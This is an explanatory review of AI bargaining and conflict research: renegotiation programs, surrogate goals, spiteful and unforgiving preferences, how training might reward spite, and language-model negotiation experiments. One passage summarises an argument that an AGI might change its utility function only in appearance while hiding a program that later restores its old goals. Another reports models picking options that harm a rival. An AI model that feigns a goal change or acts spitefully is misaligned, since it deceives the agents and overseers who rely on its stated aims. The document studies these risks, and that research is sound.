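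Two sides that might go to war can do something similar with a simulation. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda gives the example of two countries that both trust a program that simulates wars. They could bargain exactly as they otherwise would and, if the talks failed, run the simulation and give the disputed territory to the simulated winner. This is Powell's lottery, held only after bargaining has failed. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites single combat as a historical precedent, although it acknowledges important differences.

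### Choosing among improvements

A game usually has many safe improvements, and the players may disagree about which to adopt. In the Scheduling Game, A insists on slot 1, B insists on slot 2, and both get nothing. They could agree in advance to replace every clash with slot 3, which is worth 1 to each. They could also replace it with a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each on average, or with slot 1, worth 3 to A and 1 to B. All of these are safe, since a clash is worth nothing to either player. But A likes slot 1 best and B likes slot 2 best, and if each accepts only its favourite replacement, they clash again.

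Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. It resembles Torges's objection to second bargaining processes, which is that the parties can disagree about those too.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Their players hold beliefs about each other and maximise their expected payoffs. Even if an arrangement would benefit both players, each must individually prefer to submit a program that takes part in it.

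### How renegotiation works

In the simplest version, each program contains a default, which bargains in whatever way its owner likes, and a proposed replacement for each possible clash. If both programs propose the same replacement, they carry it out; otherwise, the default result stands. For example, two players who both propose slot 3 would get 1 each. But the proposals have to match exactly, which brings back the selection problem.

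DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program accept a set of outcomes. Their method, *conditional set-valued renegotiation*, has five steps.

1. Each player submits a program that contains a default and a rule for announcing which outcomes it would accept.
2. Each program reads the other and checks whether it has the same structure. If it does not, the program plays its default.
3. If both have the right structure, they work out what their defaults would do against each other. If the result is efficient, they carry it out.
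4. If the result is inefficient, each program announces a set of acceptable outcomes. All of them must leave both players at least as well off as the default result. The set can depend on the other program's rule for announcing its own set.
5. If the two sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap. It must pick one that cannot be improved for one player, within the overlap, without making the other worse off. If the sets do not overlap, the default result stands.

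In the Scheduling Game, suppose A by default always names slot 1 and B always names slot 2, so both get 0. A announces that it will accept any outcome that gives B no more than 1, which includes slots 1 and 3. B announces that it will accept any outcome that gives A no more than 1, which includes slots 2 and 3. No outcome acceptable to both gives either player more than 1, and slot 3 gives each of them 1. The selection rule picks slot 3, and both players go from 0 to 1.

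A loses nothing by including slot 3. If B had also been willing to accept slot 1, the overlap would have contained both slots. The selection rule would then have picked slot 1, which is better for A and no worse for B, and A would have received a payoff of 3.

Each player's set must depend on the other's program because an extra offer can leave a player worse off against certain opponents. Suppose A's only offer is a lottery that gives slot 1 with probability 1/2 and no meeting otherwise, which is worth 1.5 to A and 0.5 to B. Some versions of B's program would accept this and others would refuse. If A always adds slot 3 to its set, a version that would have accepted the lottery may end up with slot 3, in which case A's payoff drops from 1.5 to 1. A can avoid this by offering slot 3 only to versions that would otherwise have refused.

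The players also need to use the same selection rule, but DiGiovanni and colleagues conclude that neither player has a reason to care which one. Suppose the rule favours B whenever several outcomes are possible. A can announce a narrower set, so that the rule selects from fewer outcomes, and the players can still reach any outcome that they could have reached under a different rule. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare choosing a rule to agreeing on a programming language, which still takes some coordination.

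### The guarantee

The *Pareto meet minimum* is the list giving each player the lowest payoff it receives in any efficient outcome. If *E* is the set of efficient outcomes, player *i*'s entry is

min *u*<sub>i</sub>(*a*), taken over all *a* in *E*.

In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. Of these, A does worst in slot 2 and B in slot 1, and each gets 1 in its worst case. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore 1 for each player. Each player would also get 1 by giving in completely, so a player guaranteed the Pareto meet minimum does no worse than if it had given in.

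The theorem of DiGiovanni and colleagues concerns a small extension to a player's program. Let *x* be the outcome that the two programs would reach without it. A's extension adds outcomes to its set according to two conditions:

- B gets exactly what it gets in *x* or B's entry in the Pareto meet minimum, whichever is larger.
- A gets at least what it gets in *x* or A's own entry, whichever is larger.

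After a clash in the Scheduling Game, both A's and B's extensions add slot 3. A's also adds slot 1 and the lotteries between slots 1 and 3, while B's also adds slot 2 and the lotteries between slots 2 and 3.

According to the theorem, each player expects to do at least as well with the extended program as with the original. If both players use extended programs, each gets at least its entry in the Pareto meet minimum. This holds even if the players have wrong beliefs about each other, which caused the original clash. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in the early 1990s that players who talk before a game are guaranteed the same minimum, but only if they know each other's strategies.

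The proof considers what can happen when A extends its program, assuming that B does not respond by becoming less accommodating.

- If B accepts none of the added outcomes, nothing changes.
- If B accepts some of them and the two programs would otherwise have clashed, A ends up with something at least as good as the clash.
- If B accepts some of them and the programs would have agreed anyway, the added outcomes are all at least as good for both players as that agreement. The theorem assumes a selection rule that never leaves anyone worse off when such outcomes join the overlap.

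A therefore never loses by extending its program, and neither does B. The argument does not show that A gains, so DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that an indifferent player will accept more outcomes rather than fewer.

A more generous extension could leave A worse off. Suppose A also offered the coin toss between slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each. A version of B that would have accepted slot 1, and received 1, would now have a reason to hold out for the coin toss. A would then get 2 instead of 3. The proposed extension gives B no such reason, because it never offers B more than B would get by conceding or by sticking with *x*.

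DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that their assumptions cannot guarantee more than this minimum in bargaining problems, where the players cannot all get their best outcomes at once. More rounds of renegotiation do not change this, even if every round has to improve on the last. If A believes that B will eventually accept almost everything A wants, A does best to concede very little in each round. If B believes the same about A, both make tiny concessions and finish only just above the minimum. For any margin above the minimum, there are beliefs that satisfy the theorem's assumptions and leave both players within that margin.

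### How much the guarantee covers

The guarantee is much weaker when the players can divide a prize in any proportion. Every split of the whole prize is efficient, even one that gives everything to one side, so each player's lowest payoff in an efficient outcome is 0.

If a clash would lead to mutual ruin worth −50 to each, the extended programs replace it with an outcome worth at least 0 to each. But the theorem guarantees no improvement if the clash would lead to the war in the first example, because that war is worth 50 to A and 25 to B, and both payoffs are already above 0.

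The two extensions share only the payoffs that the war already gives, 50 for A and 25 for B. A's extension adds outcomes that leave B with exactly 25 and give A between 50 and 75, while B's adds outcomes that leave A with exactly 50 and give B between 25 and 50. In effect, each side offers to call off the war if it can keep the whole saving. They may still settle if one of them accepts more than the extension requires, but the theorem gives it no reason to.

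Between these cases, the guarantee covers part of the loss. If a war would be worth 30 to A and −40 to B, renegotiation raises B to at least 0 and leaves A with at least 30, but as much as 70 of the prize may still be wasted. The guarantee protects each side only against results worse than surrender, so it is most valuable in conflicts that would devastate both sides and worth nothing to a party for whom surrender is as bad as being destroyed.

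### What the players must know and believe

DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the players can read each other's programs exactly, recognise whether a program has the right structure, and are willing to take part. They describe this as an idealised setting and leave weaker assumptions to later work. The partial real-world analogues they mention are blockchain contracts and climate laws that bind a country only if other countries pass similar ones.

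The Center on Long-Term Risk stresses how much the players have to verify. B must know both what A's program will do and what it would have done if B had submitted a different program. Otherwise, B cannot tell whether A is demanding more because B agreed to renegotiate. A surrogate goal might be easier to check. If A has handed all its bargaining to a system with such a goal, B may need to verify only the change to the goal.

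The model also assumes that both players know all the payoffs and submit their programs without seeing each other's choice. DiGiovanni and colleagues expect that devices for conditional disclosure could extend the result to players with private information. Sequential moves may be harder to handle, because a player that is openly willing to renegotiate might reveal something about its strength to a player that moves later. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument does not depend on simultaneous choices, but says it still needs to check this.

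An earlier decision may also prevent an agent from taking part. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give that approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. A hasty commitment to an inflexible demand could have the same effect. The organisation still expects AI systems to use safe improvements by default, but it does not consider this overwhelmingly likely.

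The most contested assumption is that nobody will punish a player for being willing to renegotiate. A program that does not renegotiate must treat a renegotiating program exactly as it would treat that program's default. And when A extends its set of acceptable outcomes, B must not respond by withdrawing outcomes that A would have preferred. DiGiovanni and colleagues defend both requirements by arguing that B would gain nothing from punishing A, because A's extension adds no outcome that is better for B and worse for A than what they would have reached anyway.

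### Whether softer failure invites harder demands

This defence takes the players' demands as given, but a player that expects a clash to be harmless may demand more. In the Scheduling Game, let *q* be the probability A assigns to B yielding. Without renegotiation, A should insist on slot 1 only if *q* is more than 1/4. If every clash instead leads to slot 3, worth 1 to each player, insisting is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q* to A. Yielding is worth 1, because A gets 1 from slot 2 if B insists and 1 from slot 3 if both yield. A should therefore insist if there is any chance that B will yield.

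This change can make B worse off. Suppose A thinks B will yield with probability 0.2. If a clash is worth nothing, A yields, and B gets 3 by insisting. With slot 3 as a fallback, A insists too, and B gets only 1. The theorem does not rule this out, because it compares B's programs while holding A's choice fixed. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks.

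Its answer is that B should renegotiate only with agents whose demands do not depend on whether B takes part, a property the Center on Long-Term Risk calls *participation independence*. The programs of DiGiovanni and colleagues have this property by design. The players choose their programs independently, and each program makes the same opening demand whether or not the other one renegotiates. B is therefore never worse off for agreeing to renegotiate with the program A has submitted.

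But participation independence doesn't stop A from choosing a tougher program because it expects B to renegotiate. In the example, A might submit a default that always names slot 1. This satisfies participation independence because it makes the same demand of every opponent, even if A would have yielded had it known beforehand that B would not renegotiate. A stricter condition, which the Center on Long-Term Risk calls *foreknowledge independence*, would exclude this by requiring A to make the demand it would have made with that knowledge. Some researchers consider this condition important, but the Center says the precise argument for it is unclear and treats the choice between the two conditions as an open question.

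The stricter condition would affect when an AI system should adopt a surrogate goal. A system that already has the goal when it decides what to demand still wants to avoid provoking threats, because it cares about the file as much as the factory. If A sets the demands first and gives the system the goal afterwards, A can demand more with little risk to anything A values.

The Center on Long-Term Risk also credits Lukas Finnveden with finding a flaw in the algorithm. An extended program offers its fallback to any program with the right structure, however aggressively that program renegotiates. B can therefore withdraw its more generous offers and still count on slot 3 if A does not give in. The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but one of them, that B will never punish an extension, is less plausible than the original paper suggested. The Center says the algorithm needs reworking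 so that A makes the fallback offer only if B has not become more aggressive in response. It expects the repair to be straightforward but has not yet confirmed this formally.

Even a repaired algorithm would not solve the problem of agents that refuse to renegotiate. Such an agent has no fallback to lose, so A cannot discipline it by making the fallback conditional. The agent might also base its demands on crude information, such as whether its opponent uses renegotiation at all, and demand more from opponents that do.

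### Softening failure without changing the incentives

Another approach keeps conflict harmful enough that no player gains a new reason to risk it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check afterwards from the players' actions. Courts or concern for reputation could enforce such promises without the players needing delegates or readable code.

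Their main tool is a *token game*. Each player secretly writes down a move, and both reveal their moves at the same time. The moves have no effect in themselves, but the players have promised beforehand what they will really do after each pair of moves.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds promises between the players to pay each other. One example is a game of Chicken in which B has the additional option of conceding.

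| | B dares | B swerves | B concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| A swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

B would never concede of its own accord, because swerving always gives it more. But conceding produces the highest total, and the players can share that total through payments. They promise to act so that their written moves have these payoffs:

| | B writes "dare" | B writes "swerve" |
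|---|---|---|
| A writes "dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| A writes "swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

If A writes "dare" and B writes "swerve", for instance, B concedes and A pays B 3, leaving A with 5 and B with 3. If both write "dare", they draw lots to decide whether both actually dare or both actually swerve, with odds that make the draw worth −2 to each. No result is worse for either player than the corresponding result in the original game.

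Each original payoff *v* has become 0.5*v* + 2.5, which halves the differences between a player's payoffs but leaves the incentives unchanged. In both games, a player should dare only if it thinks the other is more than 5/6 likely to swerve. The slot 3 fallback, by contrast, lowered the threshold for insisting from 1/4 to zero. The disadvantage is that the players still sometimes crash.

The players can avoid crashing altogether by bringing in an outsider. In the same game without the option of conceding, every outcome gives the players a total of 6, except when both dare, which gives them −18. The players sell the outsider a contract that pays 24 if both write "dare" and nothing otherwise. They also promise to carry out a peaceful outcome whatever they write, and to pay each other so that each ends up with the payoff for the written moves plus half the price of the contract. If both write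 "dare", each still ends up with −9 plus half the price, because the 24 saved by avoiding the crash goes to the outsider.

If each player writes "dare" with probability 1/6, the contract is worth 24/36, or 2/3, to the buyer. A buyer who pays that price raises the players' expected total from 16/3 to 6, the highest total possible in the game. The players' incentives stay the same only if the buyer has no influence over them and the price doesn't change what they believe about each other. Payoffs must also be transferable, which is more realistic for companies disputing money than for states that might destroy each other.

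*Promises Made, Promises Kept* also considers players who can credibly reveal what they would have done by default. If they can jointly promise to act on that information, a safe improvement exists whenever the original game still has an inefficient outcome after they discard options that no rational player would choose. Renegotiating programs work in a similar way, and they also require the players to prove what they would have done.

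*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the idea to an outsider who decides which game others will play, such as someone comparing rules for an institution. The outsider can sometimes show that one game always ends better than another without predicting how people will play either.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how often safe improvements exist by generating 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine options per player. Token games with payments produced improvements substantially more often than earlier methods, and the gains were larger. The payoffs were random, so these results do not show how often real disputes would allow such improvements.

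Sauerberg and Oesterheld also measured how much the players would disagree about which improvement to adopt. Payments tended to make this choice harder, because they give the players more ways to divide the gains. Changing the delegates' instructions, as in the dispute over the desert, tended to leave the players with less to disagree about.

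## Preferences that make conflict cheap for the agents

Disclosure, binding promises and renegotiation all work by giving agents something they prefer to fighting, so they cannot help when an agent loses nothing by fighting. The bargaining range depends on what the parties want, as well as on their chances of winning and their losses from war. Some preferences shrink the range or remove it.

Clifton describes two extreme cases. An agent with *pure spite* acts as if it aimed to minimise another agent's payoff. An *unforgiving* agent would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept any settlement but the one it prefers.

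In the first example, war leaves B with 25. A purely spiteful A would prefer a settlement to war only if the settlement left B with less than 25, and B would refuse that. The war is therefore not inefficient, even though it destroys 25.

Now suppose that both sides are unforgiving. A would rather fight than take less than 70, and B would rather fight than take less than 40. They go to war, as they would if they had bound themselves to those demands. But parties that had only bound themselves could gain by renegotiating, because both would prefer a 65–35 split to war. Two unforgiving agents would both reject that split, so renegotiation can't help them. A single unforgiving agent need not cause a war. An ordinary B would let A have 70, because the remaining 30 is better than the 25 it expects from war.

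Clifton considers these extremes unlikely and places them at the end of a spectrum of *conflict-prone preferences*. Milder preferences on this spectrum only shrink the bargaining range.

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) uses a broader definition of spite, under which an agent is spiteful if it intrinsically wants to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. It might want to harm everyone, only members of a certain group, or only those it believes have wronged it. A vengeful agent could bargain normally for years before anyone provoked it. An agent that punishes others only to deter them is not spiteful by this definition.

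Spite can also be so weak that it has no effect on the bargaining range. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (2025) studies agents that maximise their own payoff first and harm others only when this doesn't reduce that payoff. If A were such an agent, it would still accept any share above 50. But in an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, such an agent may raise its bid when it expects to lose, just to make the winner pay more.

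### Spite in the running example

Suppose A subtracts *s* times B's payoff from its own, so that a larger *s* means more spite. War gives A 50 and B 25, so A values it at 50 − 25*s*. A settlement that gives A a share *x* is worth *x* − *s*(100 − *x*). A therefore prefers the settlement if

*x* > (50 + 75*s*) / (1 + *s*).

The same calculation for a spiteful B gives a minimum share of (25 + 50*s*)/(1 + *s*).

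| *s* | A's minimum | B's minimum | Width of range if only A is spiteful | Width if both are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 58.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 0 |

If only A is spiteful, the range is 25/(1 + *s*) wide. It shrinks as *s* grows but never reaches zero, because only pure spite would raise A's minimum to 75.

If both are equally spiteful, the range closes at *s* = 1, where each side cares only about the gap between its payoff and the other's. War leaves A 25 ahead, and so does a split of 62.5 to 37.5. A would therefore rather fight than accept less than 62.5, and B would rather fight than give A more. A more destructive war would not reopen the range, since each side gains as much from the other's losses as it suffers from its own. Above *s* = 1, both sides would even prefer a more destructive war. With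 *s* = 2, an extra loss of 10 on both sides is worth −10 + 20 = 10 to each.

Milder spite is dangerous because it makes the other causes of conflict worse. In the example with private information, B was either weak or strong, and A could make a safe offer of 55 or a risky offer of 25 that a strong B would refuse. Without spite, A makes the risky offer if the probability that B is weak is above 0.45. With *s* = 0.5, the threshold falls to about 0.36, because A also values leaving a weak B with less. If B is weak with probability 0.4, this spite makes A switch from the safe offer to the risky one, which has a 60 percent chance of leading to war.

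### A taste for risk

Clifton also counts risk-seeking as a conflict-prone preference. Suppose war damages the prize, so that the winner gets 75 instead of 100 and the loser gets nothing. A wins with probability 0.6. If both sides are risk neutral, A needs at least 45 and B at least 30, so they can easily agree on how to split the 100.

Now suppose that each side values an amount at its square. War is then worth 0.6 × 75² = 3,375 to A, the same as a guaranteed 58, and 0.4 × 75² = 2,250 to B, the same as a guaranteed 47. Together they need about 105, so no fixed split of the 100 can satisfy both. A fixed split could satisfy both only if war would destroy more than about 29 of the prize.

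As in the earlier example of risk-seeking, both sides would still prefer a lottery to war if the loser were bound to accept the result. At the same odds, a lottery over the undamaged prize is worth 6,000 to A and 4,000 to B. A lottery would not help two agents with *s* = 1, since any odds that improve the expected gap for one worsen it for the other.

Macé and colleagues mention an excessive concern for honour or status as another preference of this kind. In the first example, if each side saw accepting any compromise as a loss of status worth 13, A would need 63 and B would need 38, which together is one more than there is to divide.

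### Choosing to become harder to bargain with

Preferences that make an agent more prone to conflict can benefit it. If B makes the final offer in the first example and knows A's preferences, it must offer 50 to an ordinary A but about 58 to a spiteful A with *s* = 0.5. The spiteful A gets about 8 more without fighting.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an AGI might give itself such preferences on purpose. A utility function describes how much an agent values each outcome, and an agent usually has a strong reason to keep the one it has. For example, an AGI that wants only paperclips would reject a proposal to make it want thumbtacks instead, because the change would result in fewer paperclips.

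Miller and colleagues identify three conditions that are likely to hold in most exceptions: the AGI expects that adopting the new utility function will serve its old one better, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe the change. If the other agents respond to what the AGI wants, it is not enough for the AGI to keep its old goals and act as the new ones would require. An opponent that can read its goals will see that it has no reason to carry out a threat that would leave it worse off.

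Miller and colleagues give the example of a negotiation over $100 in which both sides get nothing if they fail to agree. An ordinary opponent will probably offer $80 to an AGI that would find any smaller share extremely painful. If two such AGIs meet, both get nothing. They chose to be this unforgiving, and the choice has the same drawback as making any other firm demand before knowing the other side's. Miller and colleagues also quote the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who suggested in 2008 that an agent might deter attacks by adding to its utility function a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge harms the agent itself.

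An AGI might similarly make itself hate giving in to blackmail, but it would first have to define blackmail. Miller and colleagues point out that a negotiator who insists on $80 looks rather like a blackmailer, but a negotiator who asks for $50 does not, and neither does a café that withholds a coffee until the customer pays. An AGI that defined blackmail too broadly might refuse ordinary bargains.

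The ability to change their own preferences could also make agents more cooperative. An AGI that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks could each adopt the goal of making both, so that neither has a reason to betray the other. But other agents would have grounds for suspicion, because an AGI gains most by only appearing to change, and it might hide a program that later restores its old goals. Miller and colleagues conclude that nobody can say with much confidence how an AGI would alter its preferences to negotiate better.

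An earlier version of the paper, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, extends the argument to an extreme case in which many AGIs compete for resources they need to survive, have the same technology, do not coordinate to limit competition, and die if they fall even slightly behind. If AGIs get more resources when their utility functions give more weight to influencing other agents, those that keep much of their original goals will die out, and the survivors will end up wanting almost the same things. They would not necessarily be spiteful, because a reputation for revenge deters blackmailers but loyalty attracts allies, and it is unclear from the argument which would matter more. Few environments are likely to meet all four conditions.

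### How training could reward spite

Training could give an AI system conflict-prone preferences. Developers keep the versions that score well, and spite may raise a version's score. Macé and colleagues describe two ways this could happen.

Spite can frighten opponents into conceding, as in the example where B offers 58. Economists have studied this with models in which agents act on their preferences and selection favours the preferences of the agents who earn the most. Selection can favour spite in games like Chicken, where each side gains less from daring the more likely the other is to dare. But Macé and colleagues cite a 2007 result that selection does not favour preferences about other agents' payoffs if nobody can observe those preferences. Whether training favours spite in this way therefore depends on how much the agents can learn about one another.

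Spite can also benefit an agent directly if developers select on relative performance. Suppose two agents have scores of 10 and 12, and the first can give up 2 points to lower the second's score by 5. The scores become 8 and 7, so if developers keep the agent with the higher score, the first gains by harming its rival even though its own score fell. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* raises the same problem for tournaments between strategies in games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where organisers must decide how to reward the results.

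Biologists have argued about a similar effect for decades. W. D. Hamilton suggested in 1970 that natural selection could favour harming others indiscriminately in a small population. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, agree that such behaviour can evolve but call it selfish rather than spiteful, because harming a neighbour reduces competition and the animal that did the harm shares in the benefit. Suppose the animal loses 1 unit of fitness by doing the harm, and the reduced competition produces a benefit of 10 units, spread evenly over the whole population. In a population of 5, the animal gets back 2 units and gains overall. In a population of 50, it gets back 0.2 and loses overall. In their models, true spite evolves only if animals can direct the harm at individuals less closely related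 to them than the rest.

This correction matters less for AI than it might seem, because biologists classify an act by its effect on reproduction, while Macé and colleagues classify it by its motive. Training that rewards harm as a way to win could still produce an agent that wants to cause harm. The population sizes do suggest that the danger is greatest when few agents compete, since taking points from one rival helps an agent come first out of two much more than it helps it come first out of a hundred.

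*Spite and the scale of competition* (Gardner and West, 2004) also shows that local competition, among a few neighbours, favours spite, and that the conditions for spite are less restrictive than biologists had assumed. *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa* (Inglis, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) reports a test in a bacterium, in which selection favoured spiteful strains more under local than under global competition.

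Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021), in *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, simulated something closer to machine learning. In each round, 50 agents chose partners for a game. They learned from experience whom to choose, and occasionally copied the strategy of an agent with a higher average payoff. In the game, a spiteful agent gives up a little of its own payoff to reduce its partner's by more. For example, if spite lowers the agent's own payoff by 0.1 and its partner's by 0.9, two social agents get 1 each, while a spiteful agent gets 0.9 and leaves a social partner with 0.1. Within a single encounter, an agent always gets less by being spiteful than by being social.

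Spite took over the population when the harm was large enough relative to the payoff that spiteful agents gave up to inflict it. All the agents learned to visit social agents and avoid spiteful ones, so spiteful agents met each other less and less often, which raised their average payoff. The social agents' average grew more slowly because spiteful agents kept visiting them, and it eventually fell behind. When Fulker and colleagues had the agents copy whoever had the highest *total* payoff, spite quickly died out. The outcome depended on what the model rewarded, although its agents had only two fixed strategies and were far simpler than a trained neural network.

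Selection can also favour stubbornness. Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, assume that rational bargainers are at a disadvantage because their behaviour is more sophisticated. However small that disadvantage, a stable population must include some bargainers who are not fully rational. Clifton reads this as a way for unforgiving agents to persist.

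### Learning the wrong lesson from people

AI systems that learn from human behaviour may also pick up preferences that make conflict more likely. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* describes acts that leave both parties worse off as rare in animals but surprisingly common in humans. According to Macé and colleagues, few people want to do great harm to everyone, but a desire to punish perceived wrongdoing is ubiquitous. People take revenge in laboratory games even when they know they won't meet the other player again. A system trained to imitate people could learn to value revenge for its own sake.

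A system could also infer spite where there is none. Negotiators often overestimate how far one side's gain is the other's loss, a mistake called the *fixed-pie error*. Suppose a manager refuses a supplier's request for earlier payment, wrongly believing that anything good for the supplier is bad for the firm. An AI system that knows the request would cost the firm nothing might conclude that the manager dislikes seeing the supplier gain, and negotiate accordingly.

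Training can also preserve a policy of harsh punishment because no agent ever triggers it. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If no agent betrays another during training, this policy never harms any of them, so nothing teaches them to be more lenient. The first accidental betrayal after deployment could then start a permanent conflict.

Macé and colleagues suggest scoring agents on absolute performance, replacing some zero-sum games in training, and filtering spiteful examples out of human data. They acknowledge that an agent without spite may get worse offers. In the first example, B can offer A 50 instead of 58 if it knows that A has lost its spite. They expect this effect to be small, since other agents may not know about the change or may already have fixed their demands. They think these measures would matter most for an AI system whose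 developers had otherwise failed to control its goals, but they are less sure the measures would work on such a system.

### What experiments have measured

There is little direct evidence on whether trained AI agents are spiteful. The closest measurement comes from Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, who gave eight language models a choice of how to allocate points to themselves and another model. In one version the options were:

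| Option | Points for the model | Points for the other |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 1 |
| C | 2 | −2 |
| D | −1 | −6 |

An agent should choose A if *s* is below 1/6, B if *s* is between 1/6 and 2/3, and C or D only if *s* is higher, by the formula used earlier. Llama 4 Maverick moved towards options that heavily penalised the other model, even when they lowered its own score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B, giving up one point to take six from the other model, although they justified their choices as ethical. In another version, a Qwen model gave up four points to lower its opponent's score after an aggressive move.

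These choices are weak evidence of spite. The prompts described a 100-point evaluation and told each model whether it was ahead or behind, so a model may simply have understood that it was supposed to win. The researchers also made up the other model's moves. The study's questionnaires about envy relied on the models' own reports, which Ramamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge may not reflect anything the models experience. They also note that differences in training complicate comparisons between the models.

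More recent evidence points the other way. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) assigned models a private payoff to maximise and let them choose an action that benefited the group but lowered that payoff. Anthropic's Fable model chose it in 97.9 percent of such cases and its Opus model in 46.3 percent, although both correctly identified which action gave them the higher payoff. This behaviour resembles a negative *s*. If A and B each added half of the other's payoff to their own, the bargaining range in the first example would grow from 25 to 75. But models that accept a lower payoff to help a group may behave differently towards a rival that has threatened them.

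Neither experiment tested the training hypothesis directly. A direct test would train some of a set of identical models on absolute scores and the others on relative scores, then measure how much each would give up to harm another agent in an unfamiliar setting.

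## What current AI agents do in bargaining and conflict experiments

The theory assumes that agents know what they want and act on it. Language models first learn to imitate text, and developers then usually train them to be helpful, so they may not bargain as the theory describes. Researchers have tested them in trade, where a failed negotiation means no sale, and in simulated conflict. The trade experiments give more exact results because the experimenters set how much a deal is worth to each side and can calculate what a failure cost.

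### Trading with hidden prices

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five models. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products. The seller had a secret minimum price and the buyer a secret maximum. For 400 of the products, the buyer's maximum was at least the seller's minimum, so a bargaining range existed. For the other 200, at least one side would have lost money on any sale.

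The seller posts a price, and the two sides then take turns for up to ten rounds. They can write whatever they like to each other, but a sale happens only when one side accepts a formal offer. Either side can also walk away.

The agents reached a deal in about 94 percent of the cases where one was possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem gives a reason to expect some failures, but it describes agents in equilibrium, and these models may not have been in one. Results differed by model and role.

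| Model | Deals as buyer | Deals as seller | Share of gain as buyer | Share of gain as seller | Opening price, as a multiple of the seller's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 95.6% | 47.2% | 77.0% | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 72.6% | 2.06 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 34.1% | 57.7% | 2.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.4% | 92.1% | 35.1% | 49.6% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.4% | 94.9% | 24.3% | 57.6% | 2.14 |

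As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened far higher than any other model and still closed the most deals, probably because it then lowered its price quickly. Each round, it cut the gap between its asking price and its minimum by an average of 55 percent, the most of any seller. With a minimum of 100, it would open at 304, then ask for about 192, 141 and 119 in the next three rounds. Opening high gave it room to find out what the buyer would pay, and it seldom held to a high price long enough to lose the sale.

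Gemini 2.5 Pro was the slowest seller to concede, at 43 percent a round. It took a large share of the gain but closed the fewest deals. Asking for more therefore still risks refusal, but this trade-off may depend more on how a seller concedes than on its opening offer. The experiment can't settle this with only five models that differ in many ways. The instructions also advised every model to open aggressively and pace its concessions, so the experiment partly measures how well each model followed that advice.

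Conceding quickly did not guarantee a deal either. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest but closed the fewest deals, got the smallest share, and ended negotiations soonest.

The agents rarely accepted a price that lost them money. When a profitable deal was possible, each model accepted a loss in fewer than 1 percent of its negotiations. When none was possible, buyers accepted a loss at most 0.4 percent of the time, and sellers did so between 0 percent (o3) and 2.3 percent (GPT-4.1) of the time. But these rates depended heavily on the opponent. When no profitable deal was possible and o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum in 11.5 percent of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 percent. A high agreement rate can therefore include deals that one side should have refused.

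Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller models, versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models first imitated negotiations that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had conducted with itself. They then practised against GPT-4.1, with reinforcement learning that rewarded good results.

The two training stages had opposite effects. Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the gain in most cases but usually reduced the number of deals. When selling to GPT-4.1, the larger model closed 97.3 percent of possible deals before imitation and 49.3 percent after. Reinforcement learning raised the deal rate to 99.0 percent, but the model's share of the gain fell back to 40.2 percent, close to the original 39.4 percent. The smaller model, however, started out so weak as a buyer that imitation improved both its share and its deal rate.

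Even the seller's own average gain fell when it became tougher. Before training, it got 39.4 percent of the gain in the 97.3 percent of negotiations that ended in a deal, or about 38 percent across all negotiations. After imitation training, it lost half the deals, and its share in the rest was no higher than 68 percent in any price range, so it averaged at most 34 percent.

Bergemann and colleagues trace the reversal to the reward formula. An agent earned points for its share of the gain if it made a deal, and no such points if it walked away or accepted a loss. Closing a deal could therefore only help its score, even when it should have walked away. In negotiations with no profitable deal, the smaller model sold at a loss 4 percent of the time before imitation training and 0.5 percent or less afterward. After reinforcement learning, the rate returned to 4 percent against GPT-4.1 and reached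 6.5 percent against o3-mini, an opponent the model had not trained with.

### Agreement that comes too late

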